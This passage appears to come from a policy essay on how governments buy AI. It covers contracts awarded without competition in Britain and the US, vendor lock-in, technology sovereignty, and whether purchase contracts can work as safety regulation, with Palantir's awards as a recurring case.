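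Political pressure can make such an offer harder to refuse. When Clifford's plan came out, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that he expected it, along with tight budgets and hopes of higher productivity, to put AI adoption at the top of public bodies' agenda. A manager who has to report some AI adoption by the end of the year has a good reason to accept the first plausible offer.

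A direct award also hides its own cost, because no one learns what the companies that weren't invited would have charged.

Eyre adds that agencies have fewer real alternatives than the list of vendors suggests. Dozens of contractors sell AI services to the government, but most of the computing behind them comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so two bidders may be renting from the same company. Government work can strengthen the leading firms further, especially if they are allowed to use public data to train their own products. Eyre recommends that agencies bar this use, spread cloud contracts over several providers, and ban egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a provider's system. Some of these measures would help even when an agency buys without a tender.

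Eyre wrote under President Biden, in response to draft guidance that is no longer in force. Concern about dependence has continued under President Trump. GAO reports that OMB, in its April 2025 instructions on buying AI, told agencies to include contract terms on vendor lock-in.

*Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), by Good Law Project, a British group that brings legal challenges against the government, counted more than 280 AI contracts awarded without competition. In it, the group's Duncan McCann accused public bodies of "sneaking AI contracts through", which he said put taxpayers' money at risk and sent sensitive data to technology firms around the world. The concern about money follows from the lack of competing prices. The concern about data is a weaker argument for tenders, because a foreign firm could win a tender too, and the contract protects the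 data. Many of the awards were also below the thresholds at which the law requires competition.

Critics say that a cheap first deal weakens the buyer's bargaining power later. Onwurah's example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company that began working for the British state during the Covid-19 pandemic for a nominal £1. It later won a £330 million contract from the National Health Service (NHS) and, without a competitive tender, a £240 million contract from the Ministry of Defence. Onwurah argues that relying on a few suppliers limits the government's ability to negotiate a better price. However, Palantir might have won the later contracts without the £1 deal, and Onwurah herself says that several firms offer this kind of software.

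In the United States, Nicolas Chaillan, the chief executive of Ask Sage, made a similar objection to GSA's one-dollar AI deals, complaining in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) of one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage sells AI products to the same agencies and loses business when a competitor charges a dollar. That gives Chaillan a motive to complain, but an agency would still want to know the second-year price. GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the company's protests in December 2025 without deciding whether the deals were fair. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO said it doesn't review how agencies administer existing contracts.

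### Dependence on foreign suppliers

British critics worry about dependence on American suppliers as well as price. Most of the companies that build leading AI models are American, and the American government can limit what they sell abroad. MPs call this a question of technology sovereignty, though they don't agree on what the term means.

In a debate on 10 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the MP Martin Wrigley defined sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off". The House of Commons Library had offered a looser definition, under which an organisation is sovereign if it can make informed choices about its digital future. Onwurah objected that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft would then count as sovereignty. A council with two American suppliers and a tested way to switch between them could meet the Library's definition, but no hosted American model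 could meet Wrigley's, even if many suppliers had bid for the contract.

Onwurah said that American law allows the United States to cut a British company off from American cloud services and AI tools by putting it on a restricted list, and to compel American companies to hand over data they store in Britain. As an example of indirect dependence, she cited reports that Palantir's defence work relied on models from Anthropic, an American AI developer that the US government had just declared a supply-chain risk. She asked whether British military systems might stop working because of a dispute in which Britain had no part.

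A more direct example came in July 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) pointed to new American export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Computer Weekly reported the committee's view that these effectively barred people who weren't US citizens. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported MPs' warning that British scientists could lose access to important technology "at a whim". Buying more carefully would not have prevented those controls, but a buyer can prepare for them, for instance by keeping a second supplier in another country or a model that it can run itself.

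A month earlier, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had set out its remedies in *Rewiring the state* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, the MPs wanted a "period of over-correction". Public bodies would have to run new competitions, spend a minimum share of their technology budgets with British start-ups and smaller firms, and prefer open-source software, whose code anyone may use and adapt. Bill McCluggage, a former government deputy chief information officer, welcomed the committee's thoroughness but doubted that more than a handful of its proposals would become policy.

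Independence from foreign vendors can conflict with open competition. A minimum share for British firms shuts foreign bidders out of part of the market and may raise prices. A direct award can be the quickest way to support a domestic company. The Good Law Project's examples of uncompeted contracts include a £12 million award from the Ministry of Defence to Adarga, a British start-up, for a military AI platform. Someone who cares mostly about sovereignty might want more contracts like that one, over the objections of people who care mostly about open competition.

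Few MPs expect Britain to make everything itself. Anneliese Dodds said in the March debate that the investment needed for AI makes it very difficult for a smaller country to compete, and suggested working with allies. Onwurah wanted the government to work out what Britain can own or control, what it can get from trusted allies, and how to manage what it must buy from others. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ministers have so far declined to list the capabilities they want to keep under British control, citing national security. Without such a list, a council can't tell whether the government wants systems like its chatbot to be under British control.

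### What the disagreement depends on

A hypothetical purchase shows where the two views disagree. A vendor offers the city of Larkford its sorting tool for $300,000 a year over three years. A tender would take eight months and cost the city $40,000 in staff time. If the vendor is right that the tool saves $10,000 a month more than it costs, the delay would cost the city another $80,000, bringing the total cost of the tender to $120,000. A rival that could do the same work for 20% less would save the city $180,000 over the three years. The tender is therefore worth running only if the chance of finding that rival is better than two in three.

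Now suppose Larkford finds it too hard to leave after three years and stays for nine. The rival's lower price is then worth $540,000, and the tender makes sense if the chance of such a rival is better than about 22%. The threshold is the same if the contract ends after three years but the vendor's estimate was wrong and the tool only breaks even, because the delay then costs nothing. So the right choice depends on whether a good rival exists, whether the city can leave, and whether its staff can check the vendor's estimate.

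It is hard to know in advance whether a vendor has rivals. When the British tax authority awarded a ten-year, £472 million cloud contract in March 2026, Amazon Web Services was the only bidder. Supporters of faster buying could say that the competition wasted time. The MPs on the committee see it as a sign of market failure, in which years of dependence and restrictive licences have left no one else able to bid. A GSA official told GAO that today's AI market resembles the search engine market of the early 2000s, and warned agencies not to commit to the equivalent of AltaVista, which Google soon overtook. The comparison suggests that more rivals will emerge in AI, and the warning supports short contracts whether or not there is a tender.

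A pilot becomes harder to end as it spreads. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk, and retired it in January 2023 before it went into full use. Officials had decided that it didn't improve on their existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and they could stop because those tools were still there. The MPs want the NHS to use a break clause in its Palantir contract in 2027, but The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir's £330M NHS data contract* points out that this would mean removing a platform already built into NHS operations.

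The SoKat case also weakens the claim that agencies learn from trials. The department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention, but officials told GAO they hadn't written down what they learned from this one. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined in depth required staff to record such lessons, so what is learned in a trial may not reach anyone beyond the few people who ran it.

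The two sides differ most sharply on whether officials can judge what a supplier tells them. In *Setting the Stage*, a GSA article on the overhaul, Stephen Ehikian and Gruenbaum urge buyers to trust their training and accept that mistakes will happen. Some officials clearly can judge a supplier's offer. The Army turned down a proposal to charge about $300,000 a year for AI software in each of its new combat vehicles, a total of more than $500 million a year. But officials at all five agencies in GAO's study reported a shortage of technical experts, and the team automating veterans' benefit decisions struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor.

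The shortage doesn't clearly favour either view. Officials who can't assess a sales pitch will also write a poor tender and may score the bids badly. But a competition brings in rivals who have a reason to point out weak claims, which helps a buyer who knows little. A side-by-side trial can help too, if someone on the buyer's side knows what to measure. Competitions and trials both need staff, and giving officers more discretion requires experienced staff. Purchasing accounts for 85% of NASA's budget. A procurement director there told the same forum as Chaudhry that recent staff cuts had hit the procurement workforce, and that AI was becoming important for keeping up with the work.

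## Two views of the purchase contract as a safety rule

A buyer can bargain over safety as well as price. Larkford could tell suppliers that it will buy a sorting tool only if they show how often it misses an urgent application. Some scholars and officials believe governments could regulate much of the AI industry this way, because suppliers who want public money would have to accept the government's conditions. Others think this asks purchasing staff to regulate without the powers or knowledge that regulators have.

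### The case for regulating by purchase

A buyer can make safety a condition of purchase without a legislature to pass a law or a regulator to enforce it. The buyer writes the condition into the tender, turns down suppliers who can't meet it, and can stop buying from one who later breaks it.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, gave a recent example in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). An American executive order had set up a process, which it described as voluntary, for developers to bring their most advanced models to the government before release. Tillipman pointed out that federal procurement could make participation compulsory in practice for companies that sell to the government.

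Advocates also expect contract conditions to spread to other buyers. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other federal agency, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), its requirements for contractors can become de facto rules outside the military. A supplier may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same product than to maintain a separate one for the government.

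*Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (McCrudden, 2004) traces the idea to the 19th century, when governments in Europe and North America used their contracts to improve labour standards and reduce unemployment. Economists have long objected that such conditions are inefficient, and lawyers have objected that they restrict competition. In *Buying Social Justice* (2007), which compares countries including Britain, the United States and South Africa, McCrudden replies that they are "an entirely legitimate, and efficient means" of reducing discrimination. Those conditions mostly concerned how a contractor treats people, whereas AI advocates want to extend them to how a product behaves, which is harder for a buyer to observe.

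Mulligan and Bamberger gave a different reason for taking purchases seriously in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). Buying a machine-learning system often settles a policy question, whether or not anyone notices. One of their examples is criminal sentencing software, which has to treat a defendant's gender in some way. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the state seems to have left that choice to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger think an ordinary purchase is inadequate for such decisions because agencies are expected to give public reasons for them under American administrative law. Their argument supports more deliberation before buying, but only indirectly supports using contracts to control the industry.

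More recent advocates do want to influence the industry. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to the American military's annual budget of $916 billion and the standards its suppliers already meet. They suggest that AI companies could earn easier access to government contracts by meeting risk benchmarks. Their model is the 510(k) process, in which the US Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale. The comparison is weak because a company needs that clearance to sell the device to anyone, while an AI company that fails a government's benchmark loses only that government's business.

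The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, which supports using purchase contracts as a safety rule, argues that purchase requirements can apply while engineers are still designing a system, before states review under the Geneva Conventions whether they may lawfully use a new weapon.

The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement the first line of defence, but its figures suggest that states hardly use it that way. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah for the Federation. They found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. A contract needs only one good clause to require a bias test, so these low shares are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem, but they give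 little sign that state buyers are asking for much. Kim and Kesari conclude that states should adopt standard clauses. A sceptic could equally conclude that states have had this tool for years and lack the staff or bargaining power to use it.

### What earlier conditions did to products

Advocates often cite two American precedents, accessibility and cybersecurity. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress rewrote in 1998, requires federal agencies to make their electronic technology accessible to people with disabilities. GSA explains that this duty falls on the agencies, not their suppliers. A company could still sell inaccessible software to everyone else. But a company that wanted a federal contract had to give agencies detailed information about accessibility, according to a Microsoft article about the law.

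Some evidence suggests that companies outside government responded. In 2001, two months after the rules took effect, the accessibility consultant Mike Paciello was getting nearly twice as many requests from companies as from government agencies, according to eWeek's *A Federal Web Accessibility Mandate Generates Corporate Interest*. But requests to one consultant don't show how many products changed, and some of those companies may have been preparing to sell to the government.

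Another of Paciello's remarks, in eWeek's *ROI on Accessibility*, suggests a different cause. Large companies, he said, expected the standards to move from procurement into the Americans with Disabilities Act, which also binds private businesses. If so, they were partly responding to an expected legal requirement, and a purchase condition alone might have had less effect.

Compliance with the accessibility rules was also hard to check. In 2004 GSA and an industry council produced a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, on which a vendor describes how its product meets the rules. Three years later, according to Route Fifty's *Section 508* (2007), officials could still have trouble working out whether a product complied, and many vendors and agencies didn't understand what counted as a disability.

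AI buyers now have a similar form. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations in the United States, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of vendors' answers, reports that agencies are struggling to interpret them.

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that buyers can change a product. In 2003 the Energy Department signed a contract that required Oracle to deliver its database server with secure settings that the Center for Internet Security had developed. According to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*, other organisations could then get that version too.

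The Air Force followed with a much larger purchase. It had thousands of different software configurations, and fixing a known flaw could take months. In the meantime, attackers disrupted its systems about once a week. According to iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*, it merged its Microsoft contracts and worked with the company on one standard, secure configuration, expecting to save more than $100 million over six years.

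OMB then extended the approach to the whole government. InformationWeek's *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers* reported that agencies had to adopt a single configuration by February 2008, and that software in any contract signed after 30 June 2007 had to run on it. Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008) reported that by August 2008 Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Emtec were delivering computers with the government's settings already in place. Officials were preparing similar settings for servers, printers and mobile phones.

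These computers are good evidence because the manufacturers changed what they shipped soon after the government changed what it would buy. But they were government computers, and Oracle offered its secure settings to other customers only as an option rather than as the default. The government also had unusual advantages as a buyer. The Air Force had tested the configuration on a system with 400,000 users, Microsoft had helped design it, and a technician could check whether a setting was on or off.

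*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the broader claim that the US government's position as a major customer turned its cybersecurity framework into a de facto standard that governments and industries worldwide have adopted. But CSET lists problems with the American cybersecurity rules, including how far to trust suppliers' own assessments and whether to rely on outside auditors. The Defense Department now verifies compliance under a three-level certification scheme, which Tomei and colleagues offer as a model for AI. The scheme checks how a contractor protects information, so it would not reveal whether an AI tool misreads letters in Spanish. Tomei and colleagues accept that governments would first need agreed measures of AI safety, and that the cost of complying can keep smaller firms out.

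### The case against

Albert Sanchez-Graells, the procurement scholar who expected political pressure to push British public bodies towards AI, is a persistent critic of treating the purchase contract as a safety rule. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he calls British reliance on contracts a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible answer that is wrong.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024) compares buying AI with buying toys. A school that buys toys doesn't test the paint, because standards bodies and laboratories have already done so and the toy carries a mark. The paper argues that AI buyers have no such system and that nobody should expect them to become "(mini) AI safety institutes". A laboratory can also test paint without knowing which toy it will go on, while the risks of an AI system depend on its use. A model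 that drafts newsletters safely may be dangerous when it ranks people facing eviction.

His other objections concern who controls the contract. The law professor Orla Lynskey writes in a Jotwell review of his work that regulation by contract assumes a government's buying office can discipline both the supplier and the department that wants the product. But the buying office normally works for that department. In Larkford, the buying office would have to tell the head of housing that the tool she chose isn't good enough.

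Once the contract is signed, the housing department manages it, and the department wants shorter queues. Sanchez-Graells (2024) warns in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* that such a department may accept lower accuracy or waive other requirements to meet its targets. He also doubts that a general standard, such as 90% accuracy, could suit every use, so each buyer has to negotiate its own figure with a company that knows more than it does.

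The revised European model clauses for AI purchases, published in March 2025, include an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but leave the requirements to annexes. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells points out that one of those annexes is blank and the other almost blank. Some commercial templates require suppliers to follow "good industry practice", which the parties must then define. A supplier can therefore agree to wording that favours the buyer and weaken it later, when the two sides' engineers settle the definition.

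Tillipman's criticism is about democracy as much as expertise. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she argues that contracts, unlike laws, don't go through public debate and bind only those who sign them. Their terms can vary from one agency to the next, and the public may not see them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026 without disclosing its full text or saying what kind of agreement it was. After a public backlash, it published amended terms within days.

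Contract remedies also tend to come late. When a dispute arises under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. People affected by the system are in an even weaker position because they usually have no rights under the contract. A Larkford tenant whose application the tool wrongly marked as routine probably couldn't enforce the city's accuracy clause. The tenant might have a claim under housing or discrimination law, but that protection comes from public law, not the contract.

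American rules also make it harder for agencies to set their own terms. Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product, and the FAR generally steers them towards the terms that vendors offer everyone else, as Tillipman explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026). An agency needs a statute or a waiver to add many conditions that conflict with commercial practice. Congress can weaken the government's position further. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill criticised a defence bill that would have reduced the cost data that contractors disclose and the testing of their products.

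A government can also use its purchasing power to remove safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a first draft of GSA's AI clause would have barred vendors from applying some of their own refusal policies. Corynne McSherry (2026), in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, called it misguided to limit safeguards that a company thinks necessary. Documentation requirements can come with political terms too. White House guidance on "unbiased AI" directs agencies to obtain evaluation scores and descriptions of how vendors trained their models, both of which safety advocates generally want. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, the same guidance requires the systems to be nonpartisan, and the government decides whether they are.

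Critics therefore want legislatures to make the important rules. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that limits on military AI belong in law and oversight. Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would certify AI systems and approve their use in the public sector. Both proposals need new legislation, and advocates turned to contracts mainly because legislation was lacking. Contracts and legislation could also work together, since Larkford could cite a regulator's standard in its contract instead of inventing one.

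### When a condition changes what companies sell

The critics say that public buyers are too weak to impose safeguards but strong enough to remove them. Both claims can be true, because a supplier's response to a contract condition depends on how much the condition costs it.

Suppose an AI developer earns $1 billion a year in profit from its other customers and $30 million from a government. The government asks for a yearly bias test that costs $2 million. The developer agrees, and because everyone uses the same model, its other customers get a tested model too. Then the government asks for a month of outside testing before each release. Delaying every release would cost the developer $50 million a year in lost business, more than it earns from the government. It would instead keep a separate government version, always a month behind, for $10 million a year, and the public would go on using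 models that no outsider had tested.

If several governments joined in and doubled the public business to $60 million, the developer could afford to delay releases for everyone but would still prefer to spend $10 million on a separate version. Market share therefore helps a government get what it asks for, but the condition spreads to other customers only when selling one product costs less than maintaining two. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that GSA's draft clause would push vendors towards federal-only versions and raise prices.

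Public buyers may also be smaller customers than their budgets suggest. Tillipman notes that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' revenue. Governments often don't use their size, either. Policy@Manchester (2020) described public procurement as more of a "price-taker" than a "market-shaper". An article on state AI contracts, discussed at the Law and Technology Workshop, recommends that states buy collectively to increase their bargaining power. This would help most with conditions that vendors can easily meet, such as disclosure.

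Having more suppliers doesn't always help a buyer secure safeguards. A buyer with three suitable suppliers loses little by rejecting one, unless all three refuse the same condition. A single dominant supplier may agree to a condition if it costs it little, as Microsoft did with the Air Force. Competition also makes it easier for a government to remove safeguards, because it needs only one company willing to drop them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in 2026 that at least one competitor would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

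Both sides must also be able to measure the requirement. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), Tillipman writes that a condition must be definite enough for a vendor to price and for an ordinary contracting officer to apply. "The tool must be fair" is too vague. "The tool must miss no more than 2% of urgent cases" is better, but checking it still requires some statistics.

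Suppose Larkford tests the tool on 200 urgent applications that clerks have already identified, and allows four misses. A tool with a true miss rate of 4%, twice the limit, would pass about one time in ten. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would fail more than a third of the time, and its supplier would have good reason to complain because the tool meets the limit. A larger sample would reduce both errors, but someone at the city has to know to ask for it.

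The last condition is that the buyer must be able and willing to do without the product, since otherwise refusal is not a quick sanction. Tillipman cites reports that the American military kept using Anthropic's model in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon moved to exclude the company. Larkford would face a smaller version of this problem by its third year, so any safety condition belongs in the first contract.

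When a vendor initiates AI adoption, the government often has no chance to write safety rules into the contract, because a free trial or a new feature may start on the vendor's standard terms. In Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson and colleagues ask how cities can review AI proposals that bypass the usual request for bids. A city could require a safety review for every AI tool, whatever its price or source. Otherwise, it may not discuss safety conditions until the trial ends and its staff already want to keep the product.

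## Do vendor-led routes decide which systems are adopted?

Critics of vendor-led routes tend to claim both that suppliers start many AI purchases and that governments end up with different systems as a result. The first can be true without the second, because a sales visit may only bring forward a purchase the government would have made anyway.

Most published figures count contracts that governments award without competition, so they don't measure either claim. A government can award such a contract to a company that it approached itself. A vendor whose pitch gave an agency the idea may also still have to win a tender, and the purchase then counts as competitive.

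### What city employees described

The most direct evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked how each person's city would buy an AI system and how that would differ from an ordinary technology purchase. Two researchers coded each transcript and resolved disagreements, and the team compared the answers with purchasing handbooks and AI policies where it could get them.

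Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Employees described four ways of getting outside tools that skipped some or all of the usual process. Staff paid for subscriptions with a city purchasing card or signed up for free services such as ChatGPT. Companies, foundations and universities donated systems. Cities also piggybacked on contracts that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. For cheap and free tools, the city accepted the vendor's terms of use.

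Some IT departments could not see these purchases being made. One IT leader said that departments' smaller purchases didn't pass through any central control, so the office might learn of a tool only after someone had bought it. Another employee believed their city had never bought AI, but colleagues there said it had.

The researchers conclude that governments most often acquire AI without a formal process such as a request for proposals. The interviews don't really support "most often", because nobody counted the AI systems in any of the cities, and probably nobody could have where departments buy tools without the IT office's knowledge. The researchers also found the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. The interviews do show that cities were acquiring AI through these informal routes, and that the AI questions and clauses they had added to their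 tenders and contracts didn't apply to systems that came in by other routes.

The vendor did not start all of these purchases either. A clerk who looks for a chatbot and signs up for a free account has made the choice, even though the company made the account free to attract such users. A donated system is a clearer case of the vendor moving first.

The clearest case is when a vendor adds an AI feature to software that the city already uses, because the city never chooses between products. Six of the 19 interviewees had struggled to turn off AI features that suppliers had built into systems the city depended on, such as office software, and two described vendors that refused to let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a video-meeting service is easier to replace than an email system.

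Vendors also influenced purchases that cities considered properly. Sales demonstrations shaped what employees thought AI could do, and vendors often left out basic information unless asked. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

An official in a medium-sized city, where the council had made an AI review compulsory before any purchase, described turning down a product because the vendor called basic information about its model's performance proprietary and would not share it. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. How much a vendor's approach determines which systems are adopted therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether anyone in the city government can block a purchase.

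GAO found that vendors also made the first move in some federal purchases. Besides the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software, GAO's examples include medical software with AI functions that the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered from a pre-negotiated schedule. In other purchases the agency started with a need, as when the Department of Homeland Security looked for AI to help write disaster plans. GAO chose its 13 purchases for variety, so the split between the two kinds can't be generalized to the whole government.

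Both studies may also understate how often vendors start the process now, because cheap offers have become more common since the data were collected. The city interviews ended more than a year before AI companies began selling chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, and the contracts GAO examined run only to February 2025.

### Britain's contracts without competition

There are figures for Britain, but they need breaking down. In November 2026 Good Law Project published data from Sell to State, a firm that collects data on public contracts. It shows that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI deals without competition, worth over £500 million in total, since Labour came to power in July 2024. Another 42 deals went through only limited competition.

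The law didn't require a tender for about 60% of the contracts in the data. More than a third were direct awards, or awards for which the buyer never published a call for competition. The 60% figure is weak evidence that officials avoid competition, since a council that spends £40,000 on a chatbot without a tender is following the ordinary rules. Good Law Project objects that the thresholds for requiring a tender are very high and can exceed £5 million, but that figure applies to defence and security construction contracts, so it has little to do with software.

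The £500 million figure is weaker evidence than the 280. The largest deal in the data is a joint one with the consultancies KPMG and EY to train civil servants in several subjects, including AI, leadership and management. *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the two contracts were worth up to £456 million over 19 months. The Cabinet Office awarded both directly because it said changing suppliers would disrupt its move to a new in-house training school. Its award notice, *Centralised Civil Service Learning and Training Services*, gives the same maximum as £380 million before value-added tax, with no guaranteed amount of work.

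If Sell to State counted these contracts at £456 million, the other contracts in the data total just over £44 million, or about £160,000 each on average. If it used £380 million, the others total about £120 million, or £430,000 each. Either way, most of the headline sum is the maximum the government might spend on general training, which is not a purchase of AI systems.

Counting contracts by keyword can include a training course that mentions AI in its description and miss an AI system whose description may not. In February 2026, for example, a public body paid KPMG £10,450 for one training event on AI in financial management, according to Find Tender's *Provision of bespoke learning product related to use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A keyword search can pick up this sort of contract, whether or not this one is in the dataset.

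The same method misses large purchases. Good Law Project points out that the data leaves out Palantir's £240 million contract with the Ministry of Defence and its contract worth about £20 million with the operator of Britain's energy system. Those two are probably worth more than all the contracts in the data combined, excluding the training deal. The data also excludes orders from frameworks, which British public bodies commonly use to buy software. The group therefore calls its figures conservative. This is fair for the number of deals, but the total value could overstate or understate spending on AI without competition.

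Two other gaps in the published figures matter more here. The figures don't include the number of AI contracts that public bodies put out to tender, so we can't calculate from them what share was awarded without competition. They also don't record whether the vendor or the public body made the first approach, so we can't tell how many of the 280 deals began with a sales call.

### Where federal money goes

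American researchers have counted spending on AI contracts whether or not there was competition. Dawson, Denford and Desouza published the latest analysis, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), with Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, and summarise the results in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Between 2024 and 2026, the money that agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion. The potential value of those contracts, which is what they would be worth if agencies used every option and ordered the maximum, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Agencies have thus committed less than 8% of the potential value.

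The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value and 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts. According to a later Brookings article, only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contracts in 2026, up from 17 in 2022.

The number of agencies using AI seems implausibly low, and the way the researchers find contracts may be part of the reason. For the first report in the series, Brookings selected contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. If the method is still similar, it misses AI features inside other software, and some of the growth may come from officials using the term more often. Free trials and licences sold at nominal prices also add little or nothing to the spending total. The spending data is therefore least informative about the routes that vendors start.

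The study by Dawson and colleagues is better evidence on concentration. It found that large, established firms, among them Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, dominate total contract value, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Dawson and colleagues consider this mix healthy because it leaves room for experiments and new entrants. It may be, but a small first contract shows only that a company has entered the market. Judging whether newcomers can displace the large firms would require tracking whether they win second and third contracts.

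Contracts awarded without competition made up 14.8% of federal awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). These figures cover all purchases, so they don't show the share for AI contracts alone.

### Palantir's awards

Palantir often comes up in arguments about this subject, partly because agencies have given it so much work without competition. Federal agencies have committed $3.2 billion to its contracts since 2024, and Defense One reports that roughly half of that money went through noncompetitive contracts.

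On 4 August 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". It directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027 and to seek more funding through the end of 2028. Feinberg credited the company with helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). The memo didn't identify the products or the budgets that would pay for them.

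Defense One stresses that Feinberg also gave none of the legal reasons that can justify buying from one company. The omission matters less than it seems because the memo isn't a contract. Officials write the justification when they award a contract, or they may order under an existing one. The practical concern is that an official deciding whether only Palantir can do the work already knows that the deputy secretary has picked the company and the amount.

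An unnamed Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department routinely issues similar memos about other suppliers, but declined to give examples. Two other sources linked the memo to a programme called Business Operators for National Defense, which places private-sector executives inside military purchasing. The memo is good evidence that senior officials can choose a supplier without publicly comparing it with others. However, neither article establishes that Palantir asked for the money, and the officials may have acted on their own initiative.

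A year earlier, in July 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) had merged 15 main contracts and 60 related ones into a single agreement with Palantir that could be worth $10 billion over ten years. Four months before that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025), the Army had abruptly cancelled a planned $10 billion purchase called Modern Software Development. The matching sums are weak evidence that Palantir's agreement replaced a competition, since the two purchases may have been for different things.

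Britain's Ministry of Defence has explained its choice in more detail. Its December 2025 notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), announced a direct award of £240.6 million for three years from April 2026. According to the ministry, its data analysis already ran on Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir could license. Changing supplier would disrupt military operations because the ministry would have to rebuild that architecture, get it approved again at the required security levels and retrain staff. Defence minister Luke Pollard defended the award in Parliament on the same grounds, the UK Defence Journal reported.

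The previous contract began in 2022 and was worth £75.2 million over three years. The ministry didn't advertise that one either, according to Empty City's *Land and Expand*. The price more than tripled between two contracts of the same length, with no competition for either, though part of the rise may reflect wider use.

An award by NESO, the publicly owned body that runs Britain's electricity system, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. NESO used Palantir's Foundry software for two processes, one of which concerns grid connections. In August 2026 it announced a direct award for licences and support worth £21.2 million including tax, running to the end of July 2027. The Next Web's *Palantir gets £21m from Britain’s grid operator, no competition* observed that NESO's justification also explains why leaving will be difficult. However, NESO called the deal an "interim capability",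 which suggests that it may not have settled on Palantir permanently.

Palantir also led a review of how the Ministry of Defence buys software, at the ministry's request, while the ministry was awarding it the £240 million contract. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British business, presented the results to Pollard in February 2026. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without new competition. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, report that the ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright and later recorded significant progress on carrying out the proposals.

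Pollard told MPs that no minister or former official with earlier links to Palantir had taken part in the award. His statement addressed personal conflicts of interest but not the advice, which would help any established supplier of the ministry, including Palantir.

Outsiders can't easily check the award itself. British law requires departments to publish a contract within 90 days or state publicly that they are withholding it for security or commercial reasons. The ministry did neither, according to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026). When an MP asked the Cabinet Office which contracts Palantir had won without open competition since July 2024, the reply referred the MP to two public websites that list contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026). Journalists have had to calculate totals themselves. *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026) puts all the company's British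 government deals at £992 million, a total that includes competed contracts as well as direct awards.

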